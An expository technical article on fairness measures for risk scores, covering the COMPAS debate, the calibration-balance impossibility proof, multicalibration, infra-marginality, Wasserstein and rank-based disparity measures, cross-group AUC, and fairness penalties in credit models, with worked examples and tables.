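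ProPublica denied that it had neglected base rates. It cited a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history and later record. It also cited likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate) of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. A higher score is therefore stronger evidence of reoffending when the defendant is white. From this, ProPublica wrongly inferred that white defendants with higher scores are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. In its own table, the rates are 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants, because the two groups have different base rates.

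### Calibration and balance

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, restated the two sides' demands for a score that is a probability between 0 and 1. They call people who have the outcome the positive class and everyone else the negative class. Their three conditions are:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a share v of the people with score v have the outcome.
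- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in every group.

Balance generalises equal error rates. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the average score of the negative class is the false positive rate. With more possible scores, balance is weaker than separation, which requires the whole distribution to match, not just its average.

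COMPAS scores are not probabilities, but the two score categories in ProPublica's table can be converted to probabilities using the rate of new arrests in each. Among Black and white defendants combined, 32% of those in the low category and 62% of those in the higher category had a new arrest. Assigning each defendant the rate for their category gives an average probability of 45% for Black defendants with no new arrest and 39% for white defendants with no new arrest. Among defendants with a new arrest, the averages are 53% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

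The 21-point gap in false positive rates shrinks to a 6-point gap in average score because crossing the line raises a person's estimated risk by only 30 points. The 21-point gap describes what happens to people if the judge jails everyone above the line, but the 6-point gap is more accurate if the judge treats the score as one modest piece of evidence among several.

Calibration also largely stops a company from changing these averages by stretching the scale, because 30% of people who score 0.3 must have the outcome.

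### Why the three conditions conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues used only averages to prove that a score can meet all three conditions only when the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect.

In a group where a share p has the outcome, let x be the average score of those who have it and y the average score of those who don't.

1. Suppose n members of the group have the score v. By calibration, nv of them have the outcome. Their scores also add up to nv.
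2. Adding this up over every score, the group's total score equals the number of its members who have the outcome. Dividing by the size of the group, the average score is p.
3. The average score is also px + (1 − p)y, since a share p of the group averages x and the rest average y. Therefore px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).
4. A second group has a different base rate, q. Balance gives it the same x and y, so y = q/(1 − q) × (1 − x) as well.
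5. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves [p/(1 − p) − q/(1 − q)] × (1 − x) = 0. The bracket is not zero when p and q differ, so x = 1, and then y = 0.
6. No score is above 1 or below 0. An average of 1 therefore means that everyone with the outcome scored 1, and an average of 0 means that everyone else scored 0. That is perfect prediction.

The proof assumes that each group contains some people with the outcome and some without. If the base rates are equal, steps 3 and 4 give the same equation and x can take other values. Giving everybody the score p then meets all three conditions, although this score cannot tell people apart. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to a judge's own estimates.

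An example with 100 people in each group illustrates the conflict. The outcome is a new arrest, and each person has a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, both of which are calibrated.

| | Score 0.8 | Score 0.2 | Base rate | Average score, arrest | Average score, no arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 people, 40 arrests | 50 people, 10 arrests | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Group B | 20 people, 16 arrests | 80 people, 16 arrests | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

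Members of A with no new arrest have an average score of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for members of B with no new arrest. The designer could restore balance between these averages by lowering A's scores from 0.8 to 0.59 and from 0.2 to 0.15. But then 80% of the members of A who score 0.59 would have a new arrest, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to read the same score differently for the two groups.

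*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves more generally that only a perfect or uninformative score can satisfy two of independence, separation and sufficiency at once. It also shows that equal error rates at a finite number of cut-offs cannot establish separation for a score with infinitely many possible values. COMPAS has only ten possible values, so checking error rates at the nine cut-offs between them would be enough.

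### Near misses and ways around the conflict

An auditor would rarely insist on exact equality, so it matters how much room a small tolerance gives. Kleinberg and colleagues let each condition fail by a proportion ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome average at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

With a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105. Broward's base rates differ by more than that (0.12), so a score there would have to be nearly perfect to stay within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules anything out for Broward.

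That is a limit of the bound, and a tolerance of 5% could still be hard to meet. Suppose a score were exactly calibrated in Broward and averaged 0.6 among reoffenders of both races. The equation in step 3 would still give an average of 0.42 for Black defendants who did not reoffend and 0.26 for white ones. The tolerance is easier to meet where prediction is more accurate or base rates are closer. *Embracing Contradiction* cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models roughly satisfied measures that conflict in theory, once small disparities were allowed.

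Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace the bound with an exact equation. It holds for any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated within each group:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group make-up

Imbalance is the weighted sum of the gaps in average score among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the weighted sum of the gaps in outcome rates among people with the same score. Both sums give more weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The last term is one group's share of the people with the outcome, minus its share of those without it. Kleinberg's theorem follows: if imbalance and miscalibration are both zero, either the error is zero or the base rates are equal.

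The two-category version of COMPAS illustrates the equation. The mean squared error is 0.226. Black defendants are 66% of the people with a new arrest and 55% of those without, a difference of 0.116, so the right-hand side is 0.0263. On the left, imbalance accounts for 0.0147 and miscalibration for 0.0116. The score did not fully satisfy either side's preferred measure, and the two errors were in opposite directions. Black defendants had higher scores than white defendants with the same outcome, but they also had more new arrests than white defendants in the same category.

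A more accurate score would shrink the total. A change that doesn't affect accuracy can only move unfairness from one term to the other, which is mostly what Elzayn and Goldin saw when they tried existing fairness methods on benchmark data. However, their sums include both positive and negative gaps, so a gap against a group at one score can cancel a gap in its favour at another, and the total can be near zero even when individual gaps are large.

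*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a proposal by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar to calibrate the score but equalise error rates only for the decisions based on it, which is possible under certain conditions. The paper itself considers people who change their behaviour in response to the rule. It proves that some rule can then achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive values, even if the groups face quite different incentives. The equation for false positive rates implies that such a rule must meet a demanding requirement for a risk score, which is to make the groups' base rates equal, unless its predictions are perfect.

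Scores that predict an amount, such as the cost of insurance claims, can sometimes avoid the conflict between calibration and balance. Suppose drivers with a predicted cost of $50 turn out to cost either $0 or $100, with equal chances, and drivers with a predicted cost of $250 turn out to cost either $200 or $300, also with equal chances. The predictions are calibrated, and they are balanced because drivers with the same actual cost all had the same prediction, whatever their group. This holds even if one group has a much larger share of expensive drivers, and even though no prediction is exactly right. Elzayn and Goldin give another such example, and conditions under which the conflict returns. In practice, even risky drivers often have no claims, so drivers who cost $0 can have very different predictions.

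### Calibration is easy to carry over and easy to satisfy

Predictive value extends to a score more naturally than any other yes/no measure. The extension is calibration, which needs no cut-off and works for amounts as well as probabilities. Calibration also matters to anyone who acts on the score. COMPAS was much further from calibration by sex than by race. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women in Broward with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who took the score at face value would have jailed some women who were less risky than men the same judge released.

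*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for turning a calibrated score into decisions with equal predictive values across groups, which an ordinary cut-off does not guarantee. It also shows that small errors in the score produce only small gaps in predictive values. For instance, if the score is off by at most 3 percentage points in either group, the gap is at most 6 points.

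But calibration is a weak safeguard. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants. Within each postal district, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live in districts with more defaults. The bank scores people by district alone, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated by race, yet it can use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many who would repay. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

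The same applies if all 100 members of group B in the two-score example receive their average score of 0.32. With a cut-off of 0.3, the court would detain everyone in B, including the 80 people whose risk is only 0.2, while with a cut-off of 0.5 it would release them all, including the 20 whose risk is 0.8. Giving everyone the group average can therefore hurt or favour the group, depending on whether that average is above or below the cut-off.

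Sufficiency alone is an even weaker condition than calibration. It holds even for a score that ranks everyone backwards by giving 1 − r to a person whose true risk is r, because people with the same score still have the same risk. A score can also be perfectly calibrated to the wrong outcome, as happened with a US health-care programme that predicted cost.

Calibration also tends to arrive without any effort. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, studied ordinary training, which minimises prediction error and pays no attention to groups. They compared the trained score with the best possible one, which uses all the available features and also knows each person's group. Let the excess error be the difference between the two scores' average squared errors. The average calibration gap is then at most

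4 × √(excess error)

Because of the square root, the excess error must be very small to guarantee a small gap. An excess of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 40 percentage points, and an excess of 0.0001 still allows 4. The limit for a single group is 2 × √(excess error ÷ the group's share of the population), so it is looser for smaller groups. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, an excess of 0.0001 allows a gap of up to about 6 points.

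In tests on the Adult income data and the Broward records, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training came fairly close to calibration for many groups, even when the model didn't use group membership. They also proved that as a score trained this way approaches the best possible one, it must violate separation and independence if base rates differ, unless the outcome is almost perfectly predictable. So a vendor that shows its score is calibrated may have shown only that it trained a decent model. However, as COMPAS illustrates, a model that leaves out sex can be badly calibrated for women if sex helps to predict the outcome and the other features don't reveal it.

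### Calibration for many groups at once

A score can be calibrated for women and for Black people but not for Black women. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) explains that correcting the score separately for each group fails when groups overlap or are too numerous to list. A correction for women also changes the scores of Black women, and a later correction for Black people changes them again. The paper also proves that estimating how far an existing score is from multicalibration can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated score. This is a problem for outside auditors, who have to assess the existing score and cannot retrain it.

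An error measure can hide large errors in small groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that the usual theoretical measure multiplies each group's error by the group's share of the data. If a score is wrong by 20 percentage points for a group that makes up 1% of the data, that group's weighted error is only 0.002. The paper therefore also reports the worst error after dividing by group share, which restores the small group's error to 20 percentage points. Part of that error may be due to chance, because the group has few people.

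Data requirements grow quickly when a model has to predict more than an average. An insurer, for example, might want both the mean and the variance of a customer's cost. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions of k such properties, where each depends on the ones before it. For k of 2 or more, the number of records needed to keep the multicalibration error below ε grows roughly as 1/ε^(k+2). With two properties, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data.

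### The infra-marginality objection

Corbett-Davies and Goel think comparing error rates is a mistake. In their view, fairness in the usual legal and economic sense depends on whether a court detains people from both groups at the same risk threshold, or margin. Error rates also depend on people far from the margin, and so on how risk is distributed within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

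In the example with two scores, suppose a court detains everyone who scores 0.8, which is accurate for both groups. Of the people who would not have been arrested again, it detains 10 of 50 in group A (20%) and 4 of 68 in group B (6%). The false positive rate is more than three times as high in A, although the court applies the same cut-off to everyone.

In the Broward data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own estimates of this risk and supposed that the best policy was to detain people whose risk was above 25%. To equalise false positive rates, the court would have to use cut-offs of 17% for one race and 31% for the other. It would then release some people while detaining others who were less dangerous. Their paper assigns the 17% cut-off to Black defendants, but it also argues that the change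 is too strict on white defendants and too lenient on Black defendants, which requires the reverse.

They also showed that a worse score can look fairer. They gradually merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave them the average score. The false positive rates for Black and white defendants became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, which is barely better than chance. Poor information about Black defendants had not caused the original gap, since the AUC for white defendants was about the same, at 0.75.

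This is a strong argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of a double standard, but a less convincing reason to ignore them. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people in the higher-scoring group who do not reoffend have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. Elzayn and Goldin likewise defend balance as a form of horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel would presumably answer that nobody knows at the time of the decision who will reoffend, so people count as alike if their risk is the same. The two sides disagree about whether to judge equal treatment by what the court knew or by how people later behaved, and further statistics will not settle that disagreement.

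The objection also depends on the risk estimates being right. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor drug crimes, and they recommend predicting violent crime instead because arrests for it seem less biased. COMPAS's general score predicts any new arrest, so applying one cut-off to everyone may not hold Black and white people to the same standard of dangerousness. ProPublica's comparison has the same problem because it counts false positives using the same arrest records.

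Error rates show which group is harmed more by the score's uncertainty. Under Elzayn and Goldin's equation, making the score more accurate for everyone would reduce the combined imbalance and miscalibration, even if the score is already equally accurate for both groups. A large gap in error rates can therefore be a reason to collect better information, or to rely less on the score, without being evidence of discrimination.

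The objection changes when a score sets a price, because every point affects what someone pays and there is no single margin. If an insurer's premiums follow predicted risk, customers who never make a claim will usually pay more on average if they belong to the group with more claims. The insurer can still defend the difference by showing that it charges equal prices for equal expected costs, but the gap in averages is now money that those customers have paid.

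## The SCHUFA proposal: averaging the gap over every cut-off

Credit bureaus sell scores to many lenders, and each lender sets its own cut-off. Becker and colleagues, who work for the German credit bureau SCHUFA, proposed a disparity measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off. It averages the size of the gap between two groups, ignoring its sign, over every possible cut-off. They tried it on three public data sets and some artificial data, but not on SCHUFA's own score. High scores are favourable here, except where noted.

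### From one cut-off to the whole scale

As before, the gap at a cut-off s is group B's rate minus group A's. For independence, the rate is the selection rate. For separation, there are two rates, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. For calibration, s is a score rather than a cut-off, and the rate is the share of people with that score who have the good outcome.

The measure for the whole score is:

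average gap = ∫ |gap(s)| ds ÷ length of the scale

It runs from 0 to 1. For independence and separation, it is the gap to expect at a cut-off drawn at random from the scale, and zero means that no shared cut-off produces a gap. For the eight people (10, 20, 80 and 90 in group A; 40, 45, 55 and 60 in group B), the independence gap changes only where somebody scores:

| Cut-off between | Gap, B minus A | Points of scale | Gap × points, sign ignored |
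|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | +0.25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 and 40 | +0.50 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 and 45 | +0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 45 and 55 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 55 and 60 | −0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 60 and 80 | −0.50 | 20 | 10 |
| 80 and 90 | −0.25 | 10 | 2.5 |

Everyone passes at cut-offs below 10 and no one passes at cut-offs above 90, so the gap there is zero. The last column adds up to 27.5, and dividing by the 100 points of the scale gives 0.275. An auditor who measured the scale from the lowest score awarded to the highest (10 to 90) would get 0.34, so auditors should report the range they used when they publish a figure.

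### Why the average is a Wasserstein distance

For independence and separation, the average gap equals the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores, divided by the length of the scale. The eight people show why:

1. Line up each group from lowest to highest and pair people of equal rank: 10 with 40, 20 with 45, 80 with 55, and 90 with 60. The distances are 30, 25, 25 and 30, which average 27.5.
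2. A cut-off splits a pair if it falls between the two scores, so that one person passes and the other fails. A cut-off of 30 fails two members of A and none of B, so it splits the two lowest pairs. That is half of the pairs, and the gap in selection rates is also 0.5. The two figures agree at every cut-off because the pairs follow rank order.
3. The cut-offs that split a pair cover as many points of the scale as lie between its two scores, for example 30 points for the first pair.
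4. Adding up the gap over the whole scale therefore gives the average distance within pairs, 27.5.

No other pairing has a shorter average distance. At a cut-off of 30, two members of A fail and all of B pass, so any pairing leaves at least two split pairs, and the same reasoning applies at every other cut-off. A's scores would therefore have to move by at least 27.5 on average to match B's. If the groups differ in size, the same argument works by pairing percentiles instead of people.

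Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, had already proved this for independence. They also showed that, for scores from 0 to 1, the distance is the share of decisions that would change at a random cut-off if one group's scores were moved to match the other's. Becker and colleagues extended the result to separation by comparing only people with the same outcome. It doesn't extend to calibration, because an outcome rate can rise and fall along the scale, unlike a cumulative count of people, so it gives no way to pair people across the groups.

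The distance generalises the yes/no measure. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves that when the only possible results are 0 and 1, the distance is equivalent to the ordinary demographic parity gap. If a lender accepts 60% of one group and 30% of another, 30% of the second group would have to move from 0 to 1 to match the first, a distance of 0.30.

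### Mean gaps and the direction of a disparity

If the gaps keep their signs, the same sum gives the difference between the group means. In the table, the gaps in B's favour and those in A's favour each add up to 13.75, so the means are equal. Because gaps in opposite directions cancel, the size of the difference between the means, divided by the length of the scale, is only a lower bound on the average absolute gap. The two are equal when one group is not behind at any cut-off.

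The same applies to balance for a class, so a score can satisfy it exactly and still violate separation at nearly every cut-off.

Ignoring the signs also has a drawback, because the total no longer shows which group loses. Becker and colleagues therefore split the total into a part that favours the group they expect to be disadvantaged and a part that goes against it. (With calibration, a score favours a group if it understates the group's risk, so that its members have the bad outcome more often than other people with the same score.) For the eight people, each part is half of the total. An even split can mean that one group loses at low cut-offs and the other at high ones, or that the gaps are noise, so an auditor still has to plot the gaps.

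### Weighting cut-offs by the people who score there

The average above gives every point of the scale equal weight, even where nobody scores. A second version weights each cut-off by the share of people who score there:

rank-based gap = ∫ |gap(s)| × f(s) ds

Here f(s) is the density of scores in the whole population. In practice, the analyst uses each person's score in turn as the cut-off and averages the gaps. For the eight people, the gaps are 0.25, 0.50, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.25.

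This is also a Wasserstein distance, but between ranks. Ranked from lowest to highest, group A holds places 1, 2, 7 and 8, and group B holds places 3 to 6. Each person is two places from their counterpart in the other group, so the distance is 2/8 = 0.25.

Because only the order matters, stretching the scale cannot hide a gap. Suppose a company wants to improve its figures. The eight people's selection rates agree only between 45 and 55, so the company stretches those 10 points to cover 82 points of the scale and squeezes everything else to a fifth of its former length:

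| | Group A | Group B | Equal weights | Rank-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10, 20, 80, 90 | 40, 45, 55, 60 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Stretched scores | 2, 4, 96, 98 | 8, 9, 91, 92 | 0.055 | 0.25 |

The first measure falls by four-fifths, although the order of the eight people has not changed and any lender could make the same decisions as before by moving its cut-off. The rank-based gap stays at 0.25.

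The rank-based version is clearly the better choice for a score that only ranks people, because a person's place depends on who is ahead of them, not on how far ahead they are. It also suits scores whose users adapt their cut-offs to the scale, and comparisons between models with different scales.

The rank-based gap ignores the size of the difference in premiums, which matters most for a price. Under the premium formula used earlier, $1,000 minus $5 per point, the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' premiums is $137.50. If the insurer charged $1,000 minus 50 cents per point, the distance would be $13.75. The rank-based gap is 0.25 in both cases, although customers would hardly notice the difference under the second formula.

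Equal weights alone don't solve this, because dividing by the length of the scale also removes the dollar amounts. The premiums range over $500 under the first formula and $50 under the second, and dividing by these ranges gives an average gap of 0.275 for both. For prices, the useful figure is the distance in dollars, before any division. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) uses a Wasserstein distance between the model's predictions for each group in this way, and notes that it is zero only if the groups have identical distributions. Like any independence measure, it doesn't account for differences in the groups' actual claims.

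### ROC curves within and across groups

An older way to compare groups without a cut-off is to take the difference between their AUCs. Each AUC compares people only with members of their own group, so the difference doesn't show whether a score places one whole group too low. The area between the two groups' ROC curves is a stricter measure, because it includes differences that cancel out in the AUCs when the curves cross. But each ROC curve also compares people only within one group, so this area doesn't show whether a whole group is placed too low either.

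Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed comparing people across groups. Their cross-group AUC, or xAUC, comes in two versions:

xAUC(A, B) = probability that a member of A with the positive outcome outscores a member of B with the negative outcome

xAUC(B, A) = the same with the groups exchanged

If the first is 0.60 and the second 0.81, deserving members of A are much more likely to rank below undeserving members of B than the other way round. They trained logistic regressions on four data sets and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data:

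| Data | Groups | AUC within each group | xAUC for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Black / white | 0.737 / 0.701 | 0.604 / 0.813 |
| Adult income | Black / white | 0.923 / 0.898 | 0.865 / 0.944 |
| Framingham heart study | men / women | 0.768 / 0.768 | 0.795 / 0.737 |
| German Credit | under 25 / 25 and over | 0.726 / 0.788 | 0.708 / 0.802 |

The COMPAS experiment used a new model trained on the defendants' records, since the published scores have only ten values. The model ranked Black defendants who didn't reoffend as safer than white reoffenders only 60% of the time, but ranked white defendants who didn't reoffend as safer than Black reoffenders 81% of the time. The standard errors were about 0.02, so chance does not explain the gap. The within-group AUC did not show this disadvantage, and was slightly higher for Black defendants.

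The blind spot is easiest to see in the heart data, because the two AUCs are identical. Here a high score means a high risk of heart disease within ten years. A man who developed the disease outranked a healthy woman 80% of the time, and a woman who developed it outranked a healthy man 74% of the time. If a clinic used the score to allocate preventive care, women who needed it would more often lose their place to men who didn't. The German Credit gap is less certain, since its standard errors were 0.03 and 0.05.

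Kallus and Zhou also compared each race's reoffenders with all non-reoffenders, and each race's non-reoffenders with all reoffenders. The racial gap was 12.5 points for reoffenders and 8 points for non-reoffenders. White reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to be scored as lower risk than someone who didn't reoffend. Training the model to optimise ranking instead gave almost the same results.

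Even a perfectly calibrated score can have an xAUC gap, so a gap doesn't prove that the score is badly built. The two-score example from the COMPAS section, where 50% of group A and 32% of group B are arrested again, is perfectly calibrated. If ties count as half, a member of A with no new arrest ranks as safer than a member of B with one 65% of the time, while a member of B with no new arrest ranks as safer than a member of A with one 87% of the time. Unequal base rates alone can produce gaps as large as those in the COMPAS data, so the infra-marginality objection to comparing error rates applies here too. Kallus and Zhou warn that when base rates differ, calling the gap a problem assumes that the innocent members of each group should face equal risks of misranking.

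They tried rescaling the disadvantaged group's scores until the two figures nearly matched. In the COMPAS data, the figures became 0.724 and 0.716, and the overall AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. But under this rescaling, two defendants with the same record can get different scores because of their race. They present the rescaling as an illustration of how much the scores would have to be distorted to make the two figures equal.

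### What the theorem proves about the ROC measures

Becker and colleagues turned the cross-group comparison into an area as well: they measure the area between the two cross-group ROC curves. They then proved a bound that connects both ROC areas with their own rank-based separation gaps:

sum of the two separation gaps ≥ (m ÷ 2) × (ROC area + cross-ROC area + G)

Splitting each group by outcome gives four subgroups, and m is the smallest one's share of the population. G measures how well the score separates the two groups among people with the same outcome.

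If both separation gaps are zero, everything on the right must be zero too, but the converse does not hold. Suppose all repayers in group A score 95, all repayers in group B score 75, and all defaulters score 10. Every repayer outranks every defaulter, within and across groups, so the ROC curves are perfect and both areas are zero. But a lender with a cut-off of 85 accepts every repayer from A and none from B. In the artificial data, Becker and colleagues moved the two groups' repayers further from the defaulters and from each other. The separation gap for repayers grew, but the ROC measures did not detect it.

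If either separation gap is zero, the two ROC areas are equal. For example, when repayers have the same distribution of scores in both groups, comparing the defaulters with either group's repayers gives the same area.

The theorem justifies using separation gaps as the stricter test for exact parity, but it guarantees little when the gaps are small but not zero. If the smallest subgroup is 2% of the population, m ÷ 2 is 0.01. Most auditors would regard a combined separation gap of 0.01 as negligible, yet the bound then allows the two ROC areas to add up to as much as 1. The actual areas may be far smaller.

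### COMPAS and the Adult income data

For COMPAS, Becker and colleagues used the published scores from 1 to 10, reversed so that high scores are favourable. The rank-based results for Black defendants compared with white defendants were:

| Measure | Gap | Share against Black defendants | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation, no new arrest | 0.161 | 100% | below 0.01 |
| Separation, new arrest | 0.154 | 100% | below 0.01 |
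| Calibration | 0.034 | 21% | 0.30 |
| ROC area | 0.016 | 54% | 0.31 |
| Cross-ROC area | 0.273 | 100% | below 0.01 |

The p-values come from a permutation test. The analyst shuffles the race labels at random 1,000 times, recalculates the gap each time and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed gap.

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were 16 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be on the favourable side of a randomly chosen cut-off. The gap was 21 points at ProPublica's cut-off between 4 and 5, and 11 points at the stricter one between 7 and 8. Averaging avoids the need to choose a cut-off, and the disparity is still about three-quarters of ProPublica's figure. Northpointe's evidence also holds up, since neither the calibration gap nor the ROC area is distinguishable from chance. With equal weights, the separation gaps are 0.152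 and 0.163, so the choice of version hardly matters for this score.

It matters more in the Adult data, where the model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 and the groups are women and men. Becker and colleagues compared a logistic regression, the same model without sex as an input, and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees:

| | Logistic regression | Without sex | XGBoost |
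|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.922 |
| Separation, high earners | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| Separation, low earners | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
| Calibration | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| ROC area | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.033 |
| Cross-ROC area | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.129 |

Removing sex as an input barely reduced accuracy, but it left about two-thirds of the separation gap for high earners and three-quarters for low earners, nearly all of it against women. The other inputs still carry information about sex, even though the researchers had already dropped the variable that identified husbands and wives. The calibration gap hardly changed in size but changed direction, from 78% against women to 55% in their favour. Only the ROC area favoured women in all three models.

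These figures are rank-based, so they give more weight to low scores, which most people in the data have. Equal weights count sparsely populated parts of the scale as much as crowded ones. They reverse the order of the first model's gaps, which become 0.161 for high earners and 0.118 for low earners. XGBoost does better than the first model on every line of the table, but with equal weights its calibration gap is larger, at 0.138 against 0.105. The choice of weights therefore determines whether the more accurate model is also better calibrated across groups.

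### A gap of 0.291 that may be noise

The calibration gaps in the German Credit data are the largest in the experiments but probably the least informative. The data cover only 1,000 borrowers. A logistic regression that used sex as an input had a rank-based calibration gap of 0.291 between women and men, compared with 0.299 when sex was left out. The 0.291 gap is more than eight times the COMPAS gap, but its p-value was 0.35, meaning that about a third of the random shuffles gave a gap at least as large.

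The small sample explains this. Becker and colleagues trained the model on 70% of the borrowers and tested it on the other 300 or so. To compare outcome rates at equal scores, they divided the scale into 50 bands, averaging six people each. Suppose a band contains four men and two women, and each has a 70% chance of being a good risk. The women's observed rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the men's rate moves in steps of 25 points. On average the two rates will differ by about 31 points, even though there is no disparity.

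Averaging over more bands doesn't remove this error, because the measure ignores the sign of each gap. Chance gaps of +30 points in one band and −30 in the next average to 30, not zero. Fewer, wider bands would reduce the noise but also mix people with different scores. A calibration gap of only 0.052 was significant in the Adult data, which have roughly 200 test records per band. Gaps from samples of different sizes are therefore hard to compare unless the auditor also reports the gap that random shuffling produces.

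The separation gaps are less noisy, since each rate covers everybody above the cut-off instead of a handful of people in one band. The gap among good risks was 0.083, almost all of it against women, with a p-value of 0.04. After the researchers removed sex from the model, the gap fell to 0.048, with 93% of it in women's favour. This second gap has a p-value of 0.32 and could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish the change of direction that the researchers report. The data support only the weaker conclusion that the gap against women was no longer detectable.

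### The largest gap and the top of the scale

An average can understate what happens at the cut-off someone actually uses. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, a standard statistic for comparing two distributions, takes the largest gap at any cut-off instead:

KS = largest value of |F_a(s) − F_b(s)|

For the eight people, the worst gap is 0.5, about twice the average. It also depends only on rank, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it. Its weakness is the opposite of the average's, because it stays the same whether the gap is that large across half of the scale or only at a single cut-off that no lender would choose.

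If only one end of the scale has consequences, the measure can cover only that end. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) gives the examples of a hospital that intensively monitors patients above a critical risk and an agency that gives housing to the applicants at the top of its list. Its tail-unfairness measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance calculated only at or above a threshold. If an employer never admits more than two of the eight people, only cut-offs of 60 or more matter. The largest gap there is still 0.5, but every gap is against group B, whereas over the whole scale the gaps are evenly split.

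They also give a method for removing the disparity above the threshold. It replaces the scores in the top part of each group with a weighted average of the groups' scores at the same rank. Lower scores stay the same unless they exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 50, the top two members of A have 80 and 90 and the top two of B have 55 and 60, so both pairs receive 67.5 and 75. The other four people keep their scores.

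In tests on law school grades, local crime rates and Californian house prices, enforcing parity over a smaller part of the scale kept predictions closer to the original model's but left more disparity overall. The correction can also distort scores near the threshold. In the artificial data, one group's scores piled up just above it, while the other group had no scores in a range just below it. The method requires each person's group as an input at prediction time, so a lender that is not allowed to use race or sex could measure the gap at the top of the scale but not correct it this way.

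For prices, the size of the largest difference may matter more than how often it occurs. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) compares three forms of the Wasserstein distance, all based on the difference between people of equal rank in two groups. W₁, the form used so far, is the average difference. W₂ squares the differences before averaging and then takes the square root, so larger differences get more weight. W∞ is the largest difference. Suppose each group has 20 customers, paired by rank, and the two premiums are equal in 19 pairs and differ by $1,000 in the other. Then W₁ is $50, W₂ is $224 and W∞ is $1,000.

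Wang and colleagues use these distances as caps that a model must respect, and show how the least damaging correction depends on which distance is capped. The eight people in the earlier example have differences of 30, 25, 25 and 30 points. With a cap of 10 on W₁, the correction subtracts 17.5 points from every difference, leaving 12.5, 7.5, 7.5 and 12.5. With the same cap on W∞, every difference falls to 10. A cap on W₂ shrinks all of them by the same proportion. So a regulator who caps only the average difference can leave some customers with differences well above the cap.

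### Wasserstein penalties in credit models

The same distance can also be used to train a model. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues added it to logistic regression as a penalty, so that training minimises a combination of prediction error and the distance between the groups. One version of their method needs no information about a person's group after training.

In *FINDR*, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) apply the idea to both halves of separation. Their credit-scoring model combines a logistic regression with a neural network and penalises the distance between borrowers aged 25 and under and older borrowers, separately among defaulters and non-defaulters. They reject a correction at one cut-off because lenders change their cut-offs as their available funds, appetite for risk and regulation change.

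The penalty's effect on predictive performance varied widely across eight public data sets. The researchers choose its strength, with zero meaning no penalty. In data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit clients, a strength of 0.1 left the AUC at 0.774, but a strength of 1 reduced it to 0.665. For a set of vehicle loans, the AUC fell from 0.641 to 0.611 and then to 0.513, hardly better than guessing. An ordinary neural network trained on the vehicle loans already had an AUC of 0.500 at a strength of 0.1. A score that carries no information about default has no disparity to penalise, so a small distance is an improvement only if the model still predicts default. In another data set, the gap shrank with little visible loss of predictive performance.

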